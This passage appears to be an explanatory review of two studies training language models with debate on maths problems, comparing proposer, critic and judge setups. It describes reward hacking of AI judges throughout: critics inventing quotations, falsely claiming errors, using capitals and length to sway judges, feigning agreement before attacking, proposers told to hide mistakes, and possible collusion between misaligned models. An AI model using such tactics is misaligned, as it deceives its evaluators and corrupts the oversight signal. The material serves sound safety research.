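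The researchers also tested proposers and critics from different stages of training against each other. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for about the first 40%, after which neither improved consistently. Accuracy therefore stayed stable later in training partly because both players had stopped improving. This doesn't show what would happen if a stronger method kept improving them.

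### Tricks carry over to new problems

Rewards on the training and test problems differed greatly with training on true answers, but much less with training on the judge's rewards. This contrast was even clearer when the researchers used only a fifth of the training data. They infer that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning to solve mathematics. A judge may make the same mistake on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem.

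This confirms a danger that best-of-N selection cannot reproduce. It also means a few problems on which the judge is easily fooled could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

Simpler remedies did not work. In one, the judge compared two of the proposer's solutions and chose the better one. The proposer hacked this judge faster than it hacked a judge who saw one solution at a time. Hearing two opposing cases had provided most of debate's advantage in the experiments on hidden stories, but two attempts at a mathematics problem may both be wrong, and neither contains a criticism of the other. In another remedy, the proposer had to divide its solution into short numbered steps, which lowered the proposer's peak accuracy and later made the hacking worse.

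Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also tried critics that did not learn during training. These did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. The researchers conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Gould and colleagues had found that a fixed critic was enough under best-of-20 selection, which applies much less optimisation pressure than a full training run. The two results could both hold if a proposer needs time to learn how to beat a fixed critic. However, DeepMind tested fixed critics only in preliminary experiments, and nobody has compared fixed and trained critics while varying only the amount of optimisation.

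### The word limit

The good results with debate depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to this kind of judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

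Reinforcement learning can improve the proposer only if some of its solutions receive more reward than others. If the critic wins every debate, correct and incorrect solutions receive the same reward. Training the critic might also have interfered with training the proposer, since both roles shared the same weights.

The limit applied only to what the judge could read, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. Even so, critics used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution. With a 150-word limit, they became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. A subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit can also prevent a good critique. The limit corrects for one known weakness of one judge, like the word limits and verified quotations in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

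In a blog post about the paper, the researchers defend the critic's one-sided role, comparing it to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whatever the truth. The critic is allowed to lie because users will see only the proposer's first answer, and that answer should hold up against any attack. They don't think their critic met this ideal, since much of what it wrote was a crude attempt to impress the judge.

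In this setup, debate can work even if the critic is dishonest, as long as its attacks damage wrong solutions more than correct ones. The 2018 proposal instead has both agents telling the truth in equilibrium.

The researchers also tested whether the critic could learn to help the judge. They kept a set of solutions fixed and used the true answers to train the critic in two ways. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too random to learn from. Elasky and colleagues had found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. The DeepMind result shows that a critic that can recognise them may still have trouble convincing the judge.

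### Weaker judges and rebuttals

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly work through a problem alone. Training against this judge led to faster hacking, and a critic helped less than it had with the standard judge.

Letting the proposer reply to the critic made up for much of the loss from using the weaker judge. The judge's MCC held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. With a rebuttal, the proposer's accuracy was nearly as high as it had been with the standard judge and no rebuttal. A rebuttal had made no difference with the standard judge.

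Earlier experiments had found little benefit from extra turns, so this is some of the better evidence that an exchange can help a weak judge. The critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer responded in capitals and accused the critic of dishonesty. But the judge focused more on the mathematics after a rebuttal than after a critique alone, perhaps because the rebuttal gave it a reason to doubt the critic's false claims.

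### Instructions to mislead

The researchers also told some proposers to hide a subtle mistake in each solution and give a wrong final answer. At first the proposers obeyed, sometimes clumsily. One wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. After training, they ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as proposers with ordinary instructions.

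The paper presents this as debate overriding misalignment, but the same recovery happened without a critic. The reward favoured correct solutions under both protocols. Debate's advantage was again that accuracy lasted longer.

In another version with the weakened judge, the critic was also instructed to mislead. Throughout training it claimed arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge often accepted these claims. The proposer still became about as accurate as it did in ordinary debates with the same judge. False attacks therefore don't necessarily stop a proposer from improving, at least while correct solutions remain somewhat easier to defend than incorrect ones.

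Kenton, Janzer and colleagues call prompted misalignment a relatively mild test. The model could learn to disregard the instructions in its prompt, and following them made winning harder. A model with misleading habits from earlier training might behave differently. In the blog post, the researchers add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win, and that two already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

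### Critics that object to everything

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) obtained a less reassuring result in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. One judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and the other was the Qwen model itself. Some debates ended after the critique. In others, the proposer replied and the critic then responded. Each turn was limited to 768 tokens, or several hundred words.

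With the smaller judge, both kinds of debate raised the proposer's accuracy more than training without a critic did, but less than training on true answers did. With the stronger judge, which was nearly perfect at recognising correct solutions from the start, all the methods gave similar results. Accuracy also rose throughout training without a critic, unlike in the DeepMind experiment.

But in the longer debates, the judges increasingly rejected correct solutions. With the smaller judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, for example saying it did not meet the standard of a complete proof. It also learned to agree with the proposer in its first turn and then attack in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer.

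The proposer could improve while the judge got worse because the training algorithm compared eight debates about each problem and subtracted the proposer's average reward from each result. Suppose the judge initially accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of incorrect ones, and harsher critiques reduce these shares to 40% and 10%. A correct solution still earns 0.3 more than an incorrect one on average, so the proposer has the same incentive to be correct. That incentive would disappear if the judge accepted correct and incorrect solutions at the same rate.

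Wells and colleagues therefore suggest that a critic's dishonesty may be acceptable if developers care only about the quality of the solutions. They also think the hacking may be their most important finding, since the critic had no incentive to be honest and always spoke last. They call their results "signs of life". The results come from one run per protocol, and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

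### Testing the explanations

The two training experiments had more similar results than their titles suggest. In both, the proposer became more accurate, and the critic learned to exploit the judge unless something restrained it. The judge held up better at DeepMind, and that difference needs explaining.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think the questions used by Wells and colleagues were too easy for the models. This would matter because a critic can win honestly only when a solution is wrong. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, an honest critic can win at most 5% of debates, and almost all the remaining reward comes from defeating correct solutions. If the proposer is right 75% of the time, an honest critic can win up to 25%. But easy questions can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind critic also came to dominate on harder questions when it had no word limit.

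They also think that Wells and colleagues limited the models' reasoning to 768 tokens because the questions were easy and they wanted to leave room for improvement. A critic with so little room to reason may find it easier to sound outraged than to find a mistake. The limit may also have inflated the proposer's gains, if the proposer partly learned to fit its reasoning within the limit. Neither group varied the length of private reasoning to test this.

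The length of the visible critique is a better supported explanation. Wells and colleagues let critics write several times as much as the 50 to 150 words DeepMind allowed. In a preliminary test at DeepMind, removing the limit produced the same kind of takeover with the same models and problems.

A stronger judge seems to delay hacking without preventing it. Wells and colleagues saw the same tricks develop with both judges, but more slowly with the stronger one. Weakening the judge at DeepMind had the opposite effect. How much the judge checks may matter as well as its general ability, as Elasky and colleagues had suggested. The standard DeepMind judge kept working through the mathematics after reading the critique, while the weakened judge was easily swayed. The effect of debater strength is harder to assess, because neither group varied it.

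The training methods also differed. The DeepMind researchers updated all of the model's weights and cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep the two-player game stable. There is no direct evidence on whether these changes made the judge harder to hack. Speaking last can't by itself explain the difference in results, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment. But speaking last does explain how a critic could pretend to agree and then attack, which requires at least two turns.

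Repeating the experiment by Wells and colleagues with critiques limited to 100 words, but with the private reasoning unchanged, would show how much the length of the visible critiques matters. They estimate that one of their longer training runs costs about $250.
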